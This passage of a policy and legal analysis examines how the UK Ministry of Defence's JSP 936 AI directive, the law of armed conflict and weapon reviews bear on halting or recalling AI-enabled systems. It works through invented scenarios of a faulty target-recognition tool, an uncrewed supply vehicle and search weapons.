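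The directive is more specific about who approves AI in the first place. The ethical risk rating combines the likelihood of harm with its impact, and each rating has its own level of approval:

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | Second permanent secretary or, by exception, ministers |
| Major | Oversight across the whole of Defence, for instance by the committees that approve requirements and investments |
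| Moderate or Minor | The major MOD organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

This scale is the most natural guide to the "appropriate level" for reviewing a system that staff have taken out of use, although the MOD does not link it to paragraph 91.

It is unclear which official would now approve a system with a Critical rating, or review one after a halt. The November 2024 text of the directive still names the second permanent secretary, but Paul Lincoln, who held that post, left in March 2025 as part of a wider reorganisation, according to *MoD second perm sec departs as department 'streamlines' leadership* (Markson, 2025). Four directors general now report to the permanent secretary. The permanent secretary signed the UK Ministry of Defence's open letter on AI in June 2026, but no second permanent secretary did. The 2025 report on the RAISOs refers only to sign-off at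 "very senior levels (including ministerial)".

### Residual risk and special attention

The approval level depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. If the MOD rated weapons as though they had no controls, nearly every one would need approval from the top of the department, however carefully it was designed. Rating the residual risk also rewards good design, because a team that adds a reliable recall command to an armed drone might bring its rating down from Severe to Major.

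But the rating holds only if the controls work. If an enemy jams the recall link, the drone is more dangerous than it was when officials approved it. Staff must repeat the ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest that its risks have changed, and a failed control ought to count as such a change. The approval does not lapse automatically in the meantime, so staff have to rely on the duty to halt under paragraph 91 until the reassessment is done.

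AI used for kinetic effects (physical force, such as a missile strike) and AI in novel and contentious applications receive "special attention". Staff must refer these projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the MOD's AI policy team, and notify the Defence AI Centre, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". The quoted sentence also covers other AI projects, so it is unclear whether the ethical risk condition applies to weapons or only to those other projects. If it applies to weapons, a weapon rated Moderate could go ahead with only the Army's approval. Either way, special attention affects who examines a project but adds no duty to halt a weapon sooner or fit it with a recall command.

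### A target-recognition tool goes wrong

Suppose a brigade headquarters uses software to label vehicles in drone video. All the figures here are invented. When officials approved the tool, it mistook 2 in every 100 civilian lorries for rocket launchers, and human analysts caught nine in ten of these mistakes. If 500 civilian lorries pass each day, the tool mislabels ten of them, and the analysts miss one, which goes onto the commander's list of possible targets.

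Then the harvest begins, and farmers load long irrigation pipes onto their lorries. The tool now mistakes 12 in every 100 lorries for launchers, or 60 a day. With more to check, the analysts catch only eight in ten of these errors, so 12 lorries a day reach the list. The danger to civilians has risen twelvefold, although the tool's error rate has risen only sixfold, because the human check has weakened too.

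An analyst notices the pattern at nine, and the commander plans to strike vehicles on the list at noon. Significant harm is imminent, so the duty to halt applies even on the narrow reading of paragraph 91. Without a planned strike, the duty would depend on whether the tool had breached its acceptable bounds. One mistake would not breach them, because the directive accepts that some systems can tolerate incorrect outputs if the overall result is acceptable. An error rate of 12 per cent would breach a written limit of 4 per cent. But the project might have promised only that the tool would be no riskier than the people it replaced, an argument the directive allows. The headquarters would then need to know how often people mistake irrigation pipes for launch tubes, and perhaps nobody has measured that.

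The analyst can report the problem, and the officer running the headquarters can order staff to stop using the tool. Giving the order takes a minute, but the brigade would lose a tool that also finds real launchers threatening it. If the analysts can check only 150 vehicles a day by hand, they might start with the roads nearest to British troops. The officer could leave the software running for another hour as a warning system but keep its labels off the target list. The tool would not strictly be "out of use" during that hour, but a short handover seems a fair interpretation of a safe halt.

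Switching off the tool does not remove the 12 lorries from the list. Paragraph 91 does not expressly require anyone to review a faulty tool's earlier output, so a headquarters could switch the tool off and still strike a farmer two hours later. Someone has to remove the entries and call off the strike, and the law of armed conflict is a firmer basis for that duty than the directive.

Other brigades may be using the same version of the software. This headquarters cannot withdraw it from them, so it has to pass the warning upwards. The Ministry of Defence recommends appointing responsible AI officers at working level, who can report incidents and have a clear route to the RAISO. If the tool originally had a Moderate rating, the Army could review it, but the new error rate might justify a rating of Severe, in which case the decision would go to the top of the department. The reviewers might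 require new training data that includes farm lorries, or restrict the tool to areas with no farms.

### Does a duty to halt imply the means to do so?

The brigade could comply because people had to act on the software's output before a strike could happen. If the same software guides flying weapons that search for launchers on their own, headquarters can forbid further launches within minutes. But three weapons may already be in the air, each with 20 minutes of flight left and no recall link, so headquarters cannot stop them from attacking a farmer's lorry.

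One can argue that paragraph 91 forbids such a design. Staff "must" halt a deployment when significant harm is imminent, and with these weapons the harm is imminent only while they are flying. The directive applies from the start of development and binds the people who write requirements as well as those who operate the weapon. Those who write requirements can foresee that an operator will have to comply with paragraph 91. Paragraph 125 strengthens the argument because it requires teams to analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, to ensure that humans remain "accountable for, and in control of, the effects of the system".

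However, as with drones left in the hangar, a force can halt the "deployment" of a weapon by not launching any more. The MOD also states design requirements explicitly when it wants them. For instance, teams must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to reasonably expected inputs outside the intended design, but no similar sentence requires a stop command.

The *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows that such a sentence could be short. It sets out desired outcomes for managing AI risk. One of them, quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, is that organisations have mechanisms in place, with responsibilities assigned and understood, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems when their performance warrants it. This covers both the means of deactivation and the people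 responsible for it, which paragraph 91 leaves out. The clause is clearer than the MOD's but less binding, because NIST does not present its actions as a checklist. The comparison does not prove that the MOD considered and rejected a similar clause.

The argument that a duty implies having the means to fulfil it therefore adds nothing for office software, which staff can close, and very little for a missile with a 40-second flight. It is strongest for an armed drone that flies for hours, because people could learn of a fault and prevent harm if they had a link to the drone. A duty holder or reviewer could reasonably cite paragraph 91 when insisting on that link, but a designer who left it out would not be breaking an explicit rule.

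### Exceptions, and the bar on adoption

The provisions that soften the directive weaken paragraph 91 less than they appear to, because tailoring is for requirements that a team cannot meet, and an organisation can almost always stop issuing a tool or launching a drone. A team could more plausibly use tailoring as an excuse for a system that nobody can reach during a mission, and the implied duty to provide a recall link matters most for those systems.

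The directive's looser rule for older AI covers systems that the MOD is "repurposing" as well as those still running. A recognition tool built years ago to count vehicles could therefore fall under this rule when a headquarters starts using it to find targets. If its designers never set limits on its error rate, staff will find it hard to say when it is making too many errors.

The cover note's "aiming point" allows for unfinished tools, so it might excuse a team that cannot yet measure a system's errors reliably. But a commander who knows a system is dangerous doesn't need a finished framework to order people to stop using it.

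The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the prime minister launched in June 2026, is a newer source of flexibility. It has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Ministers promised that the taskforce would work responsibly as well as quickly, but it is unclear whether the exemptions affect JSP 936. It would matter a great deal if they covered the ethical approvals rather than only purchasing rules, because the taskforce is working on swarms of uncrewed systems.

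Paragraph 206 concerns "assurance risk", the risk that the process of checking an AI system will itself fall short. The requirements may be imprecise, or the system may be too complex for engineers to trace from its requirements to its behaviour. It may also act unpredictably or change as it learns. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that in some applications these problems "simply present too much risk", and in those cases "AI must not be adopted". Tailoring lets a team depart from a requirement if it can manage the extra risk, whereas paragraph 206 rules out adoption where the uncertainty is too great to tolerate.

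The bar has no threshold, and the MOD does not say who applies it. Its cover note is also optimistic, saying that a concept is much more likely to be safely deliverable than inherently unsafe. Even so, paragraph 206 gives a reviewer a way to object to a weapon that nobody can recall. People can tolerate some doubt about how a weapon will behave if they can correct its mistakes during a mission. Without a recall link, the evidence gathered before launch has to be much stronger, and designers may be unable to produce it for a weapon that searches a busy area for half an hour.

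## How does JSP 936 keep a system within limits during its life?

Paragraph 91 applies once a system has become dangerous, but most of the directive covers earlier work that should make halts rare. Project teams must define the conditions in which the AI works, limit its behaviour, test it at and beyond those conditions, and monitor it in service. Several of these rules give engineers good reason to fit a stop control, but none explicitly requires one. A machine that halts itself would satisfy the wording of nearly all of them as well as one that a person can halt.

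Suppose the Army wants an unarmed, uncrewed 1.5-tonne vehicle to carry ammunition and water along 6 kilometres of farm track, from a depot to troops near the front. Its cameras feed a machine-learning model that recognises people, vehicles, ditches and fallen trees so that the vehicle can steer around them. An operator at the depot can drive it remotely, watch it drive itself, or leave it to drive unsupervised. The vehicle and its figures are invented.

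### Planning

Under paragraph 28, a team whose AI component carries a Major or higher risk should record why it chose AI over existing technology, here a lorry with a driver. AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*, a training card that Dstl helped to make, reproduces five opening questions from the restricted Part 2. One is how the system might fail and what the likely impact of not using it would be. An officer will hesitate to switch off a faulty vehicle if the troops have no other way of getting water, so a sensible team keeps some lorries with drivers.

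Paragraph 58 requires the team to write down where people are involved and who is accountable. The team might write that a corporal sets the route, that the operator can take over while the radio link works, and that the company commander answers for the vehicle's use. It could also write that nobody can intervene over the last 2 kilometres, where a hill blocks the signal. Disclosing this gap is enough to comply, as it is with the missile that nobody can recall.

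Paragraph 54 requires the team to assess the effects on people in every mode and at every level of autonomy, so reassuring results from remote driving do not cover a mode in which nobody is watching.

### The ODD and the bounds on behaviour

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions an AI component is designed for. For the vehicle, it might be unpaved tracks in temperate countryside, in daylight, with rain but no snow. Under paragraph 75, the team must define this operating context clearly and communicate it to operators and risk owners. The MOD's practitioner's handbook has templates for this. According to Whittaker, a "model card" records a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and a "system card" covers the whole system's risks and environment.

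If the manufacturer adapted the vehicle from an orchard tractor, the team must also identify how military conditions differ from the civilian ODD and test how far performance drops, under paragraph 36. Unlike an orchard, a battlefield may have shell craters, camouflaged soldiers and people trying to fool the cameras.

An ODD describes where the AI should work, but it doesn't keep the vehicle there. The UK Ministry of Defence also accepts in paragraph 74 that AI may make errors inside its ODD. Paragraph 75 therefore also requires measures to "constrain or bound the system's behaviours". The team can choose geographic, temporal or functional bounds. For example, it might confine the vehicle to a corridor 100 metres wide, limit each trip to two hours and cap the speed at 15 kilometres per hour.

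The stated purpose of these bounds is to make the risks easier to quantify. If a vehicle is confined to a corridor, a team can count the farmhouses there and estimate how many people will be on the track at midday, which it could not do if the vehicle might go anywhere.

Bounds can also make a stop command more useful. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the radio adds half a second, a vehicle at 15 kilometres per hour travels about 8 metres before it starts to brake. Braking on firm ground adds about 2 metres, for a total of about 10. At 30 kilometres per hour, the total is about 25 metres. An operator who sees a child 15 metres ahead can stop the vehicle in time only at the lower speed.

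A common way to enforce limits is a safety monitor, a small program that engineers can check line by line. The learned model generates a path, and the monitor blocks it if it leaves the permitted corridor or exceeds the speed limit. If the model keeps generating paths that break these limits, the monitor applies the brakes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives Dstl template safety arguments for autonomous systems with a monitor and at least one machine-learning component. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also states that AI systems must be limited by monitors to be effective and safe.

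A monitor like this stops the vehicle without a human order. It would probably be enough for paragraph 75, but if the model fails to detect a person lying inside the corridor, the proposed path still passes the monitor's checks and the vehicle drives on.

### Hazards and the division of work

Several clauses require the team to look for such problems before it builds the vehicle. Under paragraph 78, it must plan for inputs outside the intended design, such as mud on a lens, and show that the plan works. Under paragraph 82, it must analyse the effects of reasonable failure modes and design mitigations where possible. Where it cannot mitigate a failure, it must tell the risk owner, who may accept the risk. The team must also consider failures that spread, such as when one vehicle halts on a narrow track and blocks an ambulance behind it.

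Paragraphs 141 and 142 provide the clearest basis for requiring a stop control. The team must carry out a hazard analysis and report any new hazard the AI creates to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. Those people turn the hazard into a "derived requirement", an extra condition that the design must meet. If the hazard is a person lying unseen in long grass, for example, the derived requirement might be a remote stop command. The project's engineers would then have to provide that command, even though the directive never mentions it.

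The safety staff could choose a remedy other than a remote stop, such as a lower speed, a bumper that cuts the power on contact, or a soldier walking ahead. The hazard analysis must also cover security, and an enemy who learned to imitate the remote stop command could halt every vehicle on the track. Under paragraph 81, the design should minimise opportunities for attack as far as is reasonably practicable. This supports authenticating the command properly, though it could also be misused as an excuse for leaving out the remote stop.

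Paragraph 125 is about keeping humans "in control of" the effects. The required analysis covers every mode of the vehicle, and the team has to decide whether a person or the software performs each function, such as choosing the route or deciding that a puddle is shallow enough to cross. Stopping is an obvious function to include. If the team assigns it only to the software, they have to explain how anyone controls what the vehicle does after it leaves the depot. They could answer that the corporal controls the effects by setting the corridor and the speed, which is reasonable on an empty track but much less convincing on a road that villagers use.

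Training affects whether people will use a stop control once they have it. In paragraph 129, the MOD calls practice in reversionary ways of working "essential", but uses neither "must" nor "should". For this vehicle, reverting means using a lorry. A unit that has practised bringing out the lorry at short notice loses perhaps half an hour when it stops the vehicle, but one whose drivers have all moved to other jobs may lose a day's supplies. Officers facing that loss will be tempted to keep a faulty vehicle running.

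### Testing at the edge and beyond it

Paragraph 170 requires the team to demonstrate the AI across the whole ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. For the vehicle, a boundary might be the last half hour of daylight, and an edge case might be a camouflaged soldier crawling through wet grass. Paragraph 171 also requires the team to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the ODD. The team might send the vehicle out in snow and check that it slows down, alerts the operator or stops.

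Proving that failures are rare takes many trials. If the vehicle responds correctly in all of 60 independent snow trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Paragraph 76 requires the team to demonstrate performance with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, but it gives no figures. A team with a month on a test range will not manage 3,000 snow trials. A working stop command would reduce the harm from any failures the trials missed.

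These clauses require tests of the AI's behaviour, not of the operator's ability to interrupt it. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a civilian cross-government testing framework, is more explicit. Its tests for software agents that act autonomously include checking that "mechanisms for human override or intervention function properly". CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) describes the framework as a shared baseline that any department can adapt to its needs. The vehicle team could use that test without waiting for a new version of JSP 936. Paragraph 122 already requires the team to involve users in testing, so an operator will be available to test the stop button.

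The MOD's AI Model Arena tests models in realistic missions with varied inputs and adversarial conditions, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the think tank CSIS. Cooke found no defined route for the arena's results to inform monitoring after purchase. If the arena showed that the model struggles at dusk, that finding should lead to a limit on the light levels in which the vehicle can operate, but nothing currently guarantees that it will.

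### Monitoring in service

Once the vehicle is working, staff must monitor its environment to ensure that the vehicle stays within its ODD (paragraph 179), and monitor its performance to ensure that this stays acceptable (paragraph 180). They must do both at an appropriate rate, which depends on how fast things change. At 15 kilometres per hour, a vehicle that checks visibility every ten seconds could drive over 40 metres into a fog bank before noticing. Only a machine can check often enough, so part of this monitoring has to be automatic.

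Performance is harder to monitor because the vehicle's log lists only what the model recognised. A missed ditch is not recorded unless the vehicle drives into it. Somebody has to watch a sample of the video, perhaps once a week, and count what the model missed. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject matter expert should make additional checks on its output, also under paragraph 180.

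The monitoring clauses do not specify what happens when a reading is bad, but they imply some response, since an alarm is useless without one. The vehicle could park itself when visibility drops, without any human command. If the unit discovers on a Friday afternoon that the vehicle has been failing to detect ditches more often, a person has to decide what to do, but the unit can simply keep the vehicle in the depot on Saturday. A remote stop is needed mainly when a person learns of the problem during a trip.

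Research on AI assurance suggests ways to make monitoring more precise. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, bases assurance on explicit claims and maintains the evidence for them throughout operations. The vehicle team might claim that the model detects a standing adult at 25 metres in 99.5 per cent of cases. If the weekly sample shows 97 per cent, the argument for letting the vehicle drive alone has clearly failed.

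In Britain, the difficulty is partly contractual. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and reports that the directive's monitoring rules have not yet become concrete contract terms. Cooke proposes agreeing in advance what should prompt a decision on retraining, such as drifting performance or incident reports, and naming the person who decides. These triggers cover only retraining, but the same contract could easily include a threshold at which the vehicle must stay in the depot.

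### Modification and disposal

JSP 936 requires processes to ensure that a modified system's behaviour remains acceptable (paragraph 181). Tests of an updated AI must cover old behaviours as well as new ones (paragraph 172), because a model can lose old skills while learning new ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, if engineers retrain a vehicle's model with pictures of snow for winter, the vehicle might cope well with snowdrifts but start mistaking yellow summer grass for a wall.

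Full retesting takes time, and a unit in combat may want the update sooner. CSIS recommends an accelerated route for routine updates and fuller checks for material changes, which would include a new operational domain. Snow was outside the original ODD, so this update would need the fuller checks. That seems right, although the checks may keep the vehicle off the road for part of the winter.

The Army might also want the vehicle to bring wounded soldiers back on its return trips. That would change the context of use even if the software stayed the same, so paragraph 58 would require the team to re-examine how people exercise control and who is accountable. An automatic halt that leaves the vehicle in a lay-by for an hour is acceptable when it is carrying bottled water, but could be fatal to a wounded soldier.

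The directive still applies when the Army scraps the vehicle (paragraph 15). AI Knowledge Tree's *What do we mean by “across the entire lifecycle”?* describes this last stage as managing obsolescence and environmental impacts so that no residual risks remain. Paragraph 195 also extends the MOD's Secure by Design approach to disposal. If the scrapped vehicle still holds the codes that authenticate a stop command, a thief could use them against the rest of the fleet. If its recognition model is reused in another vehicle, the new risk owner must understand the model's known errors and the ODD it was built for (paragraph 166).

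### Fail safe and fail operational

Paragraph 209 requires assurance to cover the vehicle's behaviour outside its operational design domain (ODD) wherever it may reasonably be expected to leave that domain. If enemy action could force it outside, the team must carefully weigh "fail safe" against "fail operational". The MOD neither defines nor ranks the two options.

When the vehicle loses its front camera on an empty track, it fails safe if it brakes gently, switches off its motor and reports its position. It fails operational if it continues at walking pace using a second camera. Failing operational costs more because the designer has to duplicate whatever might break and show that the backup works.

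Stopping is not always safe. A footnote to the directive, using a defence safety standard's definition, defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Suppose the vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier across open ground under mortar fire, and its camera fails 300 metres from the nearest cover, a group of trees. At 15 kilometres per hour, it needs 72 seconds to reach them. If it stops, a rescue party might take 20 minutes to arrive and would also come under fire.

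Stopping a moving system can itself be dangerous. A loaded vehicle that brakes hard on a steep, wet slope may slide or roll over, and cutting all power could disable the steering. Aircraft are the extreme case. Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, cites a rule from airline crew training that even in an emergency "someone must always be flying the plane". An autonomous system that takes over from a crew has to keep flying the plane while it deals with a fault.

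An enemy can also exploit a predictable halt. If the vehicle always stops for people, someone could stand a cardboard figure on the track and shell the vehicle when it halts. But a vehicle that ignores objects it can't clearly identify may run over a real person. The designer might let the vehicle reverse to its last covered position or hand the decision to the operator if the link works.

None of this is a good argument against giving the operator a stop control. "Fail operational" describes what the machine does by itself after a fault, but an operator may need to stop it for other reasons, such as knowing that the track ahead is full of refugees. On a vehicle designed to keep moving, the brakes and the command link are among the parts that most need a backup. The control may also need two settings, one to stop at once and one to stop at the next safe place.

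### What assurance cannot establish

Engineers normally assure software by tracing each requirement down to the code. For example, "do not hit people" becomes "detect a person at 25 metres", then a more detailed instruction such as "if the range sensor reads less than 10 metres, brake", which a reviewer can find and test. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in paragraph 139 that machine learning often prevents this tracing at the most detailed level. Training produces a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can identify which ones represent "person lying down". Paragraph 144 instead requires the team to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

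The MOD also admits that individual outputs can be unpredictable. In paragraph 60, it accepts that it may be impossible to explain a particular decision in terms people understand, and it relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to buy the vehicle, but it gives the operator little help when the vehicle is turning towards a ditch for no visible reason. The operator can't tell from a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 whether this turn is a failure, but a stop control lets them act without knowing.

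The AI Knowledge Tree card *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* summarises work by Heather Roff and David Danks, who distinguish autonomy that follows set rules from autonomy that adapts. Operators find adaptive systems, which continue to learn in use, harder to anticipate, and test results may describe a version that no longer exists. The card presents training, transparency and continuous assessment as JSP 936's response. These measures help people notice problems but do not give them a way to interrupt the system.

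The MOD still relies on older methods, and under paragraph 205 teams should continue to apply them alongside the new rules. It isn't clear how much evidence is enough. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) acknowledges that assurance has limits, and that even trustworthy systems would not be free to do just anything unsupervised.

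Paragraph 208 gives planning a vehicle's route as the MOD's example of AI that need be no safer than what it replaces. A lorry driver can brake on hearing a shout or a radio call, and a fair comparison would count that ability. A vehicle that nobody can interrupt would therefore start at a disadvantage.

### Which demands point to a stop control?

| Paragraph | Demand | Force | Effect on stopping |
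|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | State where people are involved and who is accountable | Must | Reveals a missing control |
| 75 | Bound the system's behaviour | Must | Favours automatic halts |
| 78, 171 | Show safe responses outside the design or ODD | Must | Self-halting may be enough |
| 82 | Analyse failures and mitigate where possible | Must | May justify a stop control |
| 125 | Analyse functions so that humans control effects | Must | Supports a human stop control |
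| 129 | Train for edge cases and older methods | "Essential" | Makes stopping less costly |
| 141, 142 | Turn new hazards into system requirements | Must | Can make a stop control compulsory for one project |
| 170 | Test across the ODD and at its edges | Must | Shows where stopping may be needed |
| 179, 180 | Monitor environment and performance | Must | Implies a response, human or automatic |
| 181 | Control modifications | Must | May delay a return to use |
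| 205, 207 | Keep traditional methods; judge AI within its system | Should | No direct effect |
| 206 | Reject AI where assurance risk is too great | Must | Prevents adoption |
| 208 | Compare risk with what the AI replaces | Optional | Favours matching a driver's ability to stop |
| 209 | Assure behaviour outside the ODD | Must | Leaves the type of failure response open |

Suppose two companies bid to build the vehicle. One offers a remote stop command. The other offers no stop command, but its vehicle halts itself when it leaves the corridor, when the light fades or when a sensor breaks. The second bid could satisfy the clauses on bounds, unexpected inputs, testing, monitoring and modification. It might do better on some of them, because the vehicle doesn't need a radio link to halt.

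Suppose that ten minutes after the second vehicle sets off, engineers radio the depot to say that they have found a mine on the track. The vehicle will not stop itself, because the weather is good, it is inside its corridor, and the model is working as designed. The people at the depot know about the mine but cannot stop the vehicle during the remaining 14 minutes of the trip. Paragraph 125 gives a reviewer the best grounds for rejecting the bid, because people who can only watch are not in control of the effects in any ordinary sense. The company could reply that these people exercised control when they chose the route. The reviewer should not accept that reply for a slow ground vehicle, which can carry a radio receiver and a brake relay at little extra cost.

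## Do the laws and safety rules behind the policy require a way to stop?

A reviewer who wants to reject the vehicle that nobody can interrupt may find stronger grounds outside the directive, in the existing law and safety regulations that the MOD says its AI must follow. The law of armed conflict requires people to call off an unlawful attack if they can, but the United Kingdom does not interpret it as requiring them to keep that ability. Military aviation rules expressly allow flights in which the pilot cannot intervene. Workplace safety law comes closest to requiring a stop control in general, but it covers work equipment in Great Britain, not weapons used abroad.

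### The duty to call off an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty mainly about wars between states, has bound the United Kingdom since July 1998. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

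This is a duty to abort, which paragraph 91 of the directive does not mention. It also covers the farmers' lorries that a faulty recognition tool put on a target list. Once the analyst's warning arrives, the commander must check the lorries again or call off the strike.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004) sets out how British forces should apply the duty. Planners and commanders must verify targets and refrain from disproportionate attacks. People who only carry out orders must still cancel or suspend an attack if they learn that it would be disproportionate. Commanders may also re-plan the attack, for example by waiting until night to bomb a bridge that civilians use by day.

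The manual gives two examples of people stopping an attack at a late stage. In the Kosovo conflict of 1999, a pilot launched a weapon at a radar site, noticed that the site was close to a church, and steered the weapon away so that it exploded harmlessly in a wood. In the Gulf conflict of 1991, allied aircrew attacking populated areas had orders not to release their bombs without positively identifying the target. Crews who could not identify it bombed alternative targets or flew home with their weapons.

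The pilot over Kosovo needed a weapon he could still steer, but the crews in the Gulf needed no special equipment because their bombs were still on the aircraft when they decided. With a weapon that searches for its own target, the last human decision may come half an hour before the strike, so there is no crew who could hold back at the final moment. A recall link would restore some of the opportunity to stop the strike.

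The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Service Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict (JSP 383)* (2011) describes itself as a reference work for the armed forces and officials. *The manual of the law of armed conflict* (2011), also from the MOD, lists seven amendments, the latest from May 2013, well before the MOD wrote its AI policy.

### The British understanding of the duty

When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared how it understood several articles. *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998) reproduces these declarations. The most important one here limits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. This limit also applies in domestic law, because courts applying the Geneva Conventions Act must read the protocol subject to the declarations.

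The declaration makes good sense for artillery. If a child runs towards the target while a shell is in the air, the gunner does not breach a duty by failing to recall it, because nobody can recall a shell. The United Kingdom also declared that commanders have to make decisions based on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a commander who could not have known about the child would not be at fault either.

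The "authority" half of the test depends on the armed forces' own arrangements. The UK Ministry of Defence says that who has authority is determined by national laws, regulations and instructions, or by rules agreed for NATO and other joint operations. An operator might therefore have a working abort button but be under orders not to press it without permission from headquarters. The duty would then presumably fall on whoever at headquarters can give permission, but it would have little practical effect if that person took ten minutes to answer.

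### Does an unrecallable weapon defeat the duty?

One can argue from the British declaration that Article 57(2)(b) has no bearing on design. The article binds people who learn that an attack has become unlawful and are able to stop it. If a weapon has no recall link, nobody has the practical possibility of stopping it after launch, so nobody breaches the duty when it flies on. The opposite reading would seem to outlaw shells, unguided rockets and many missiles, which states have used for decades without anyone treating the lack of a recall command as unlawful in itself. The MOD's manual discusses cruise missiles, some of which can fly for an hour or more. It stresses the need to keep target intelligence up to date, since a military objective can cease to be one, but its guidance on choosing weapons does not require a recall link.

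The opposing argument is that a state should not be able to escape a duty by buying equipment that makes compliance impossible. States must carry out treaties in good faith, and the "practical possibility" of cancelling an attack depends partly on what engineers build into the weapon. On the British interpretation, each control that a designer leaves out reduces the number of people with a duty to protect civilians, which is a strange result for a rule meant to protect them. The comparison with artillery is also weaker than it looks, because very little can become apparent during a shell's 40-second flight, whereas a bus can drive into the area a weapon is searching for half an hour.

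The first argument better describes what the United Kingdom has accepted. Its declaration makes no exception for people who lack the practical possibility because of a procurement choice, and Article 57(2)(b) does not mention equipment. But the second argument identifies a gap, and it would be strongest against a state that deliberately removed a working recall link so that its operators would have no duty to use it.

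How the duty to suspend an attack applies depends largely on what counts as an "attack". Suppose a commander launches a weapon that may strike three vehicles over 30 minutes, and learns after the first strike that civilians are in the area. If the whole search is one attack, it is still going on, and the commander must suspend it if possible. If each strike is a separate attack, the second has arguably not begun, though the commander would still have a duty not to let a disproportionate attack begin. Either way, the commander can act only through a working link to the weapon, and should use it if there is one.

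The United Kingdom also assesses the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. However, in its manual, the UK Ministry of Defence does not condone "an entirely gratuitous and unnecessary action" within a larger attack. Suppose nine of ten weapons are about to destroy rocket launchers and the tenth is heading for a farmhouse. The nine successes would not justify a gratuitous and unnecessary strike on the farmhouse, so the commander should recall the tenth weapon if it has a recall link.

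### Precautions before launch

An attacker's earlier duties do more to encourage recall links. The manual, as revised by the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict Amendment 4* (2011), says commanders must take all feasible precautions to choose the weapons and tactics that will cause the least incidental damage "commensurate with military success". The United Kingdom understands "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

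Suppose a brigade has two search weapons that are identical except that one has a recall link. In 5 of every 100 launches, civilians enter the area during the flight, and surveillance detects them in time. If the link works 80 per cent of the time, the brigade can call off four of those five attacks. Using the link has no military disadvantage, so the commander has to choose the weapon that has it. If enemy jamming cuts the link's success rate to 10 per cent, the brigade can call off one attack in every 200 launches, and the commander could reasonably choose the other weapon if it were better in some other respect.

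But this duty applies only to the options the commander has, and a brigade that owns only the weapon without a link cannot choose one with a link. The commander could still set a shorter time limit or a smaller area, or use a different weapon. The commander, rather than the people who decided not to buy the link, must judge on the day whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and must not launch if it is.

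That judgement should also include the risk that a weapon will malfunction. During the Gulf conflict, the British air commander could veto particular targets. According to the MOD's manual, he did so twice because he thought a malfunctioning weapon could cause severe collateral damage. For an AI-enabled weapon, the equivalent risk includes mistaking civilian vehicles for targets. A commander who knows that nobody can correct such a mistake after launch has more reason to refuse the target, and needs better evidence about the error rate before accepting it.

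### Can a weapon review require a recall link?

A legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which the UK Ministry of Defence quotes in its 2022 policy, takes place before a weapon reaches a commander. The duty applies while a state is still studying or developing a weapon. A review can therefore begin when the weapon is only a drawing and adding a radio receiver for a stop command is much cheaper than after production starts.

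Reviewers look for any rule that would prohibit the weapon's use. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause combatants unnecessary suffering, and whether it can distinguish military targets from civilians. Under the 2011 amendment to the manual, they test for unnecessary suffering by weighing the weapon's effects in normal or expected use against its military advantage, and comparing both with existing weapons. A recall link has almost no bearing on that test because it does not change what an explosion does to a soldier. It matters much more to whether the weapon can distinguish targets in a place where civilians come and go.

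Article 36 does not mention recall or deactivation, but reviewers can approve a weapon for some uses and not others. The military lawyers who carry out British reviews might conclude that a search weapon without a recall link is lawful over open sea but not over a busy valley, where the link and continuous surveillance would be necessary. That condition would then appear in the instructions for using the weapon and bind the people who launch it.

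Paragraphs 47 and 48 of the directive help put such advice into practice. Teams must seek legal advice at the beginning of an AI project and at relevant later stages. They must also clearly communicate any "systems of control" that keep the use of an AI capability lawful. If lawful use of a weapon depended on a recall link, its operators would have to be told about the link, and they could not treat its failure as a minor fault.

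A condition of this kind need not lead to a link, because the project team could accept the narrower use instead of redesigning the weapon. Article 36 also covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare, so it would probably not apply to the uncrewed ammunition vehicle.

### Munitions that must deactivate themselves

One British rule does make deactivation a condition of legality, but for a narrow class of weapon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, because they scatter over a wide area and leave unexploded remnants. In Britain, possessing one is an offence under an Act of 2010. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out an exception in its 2011 amendment for munitions that meet all of these conditions:

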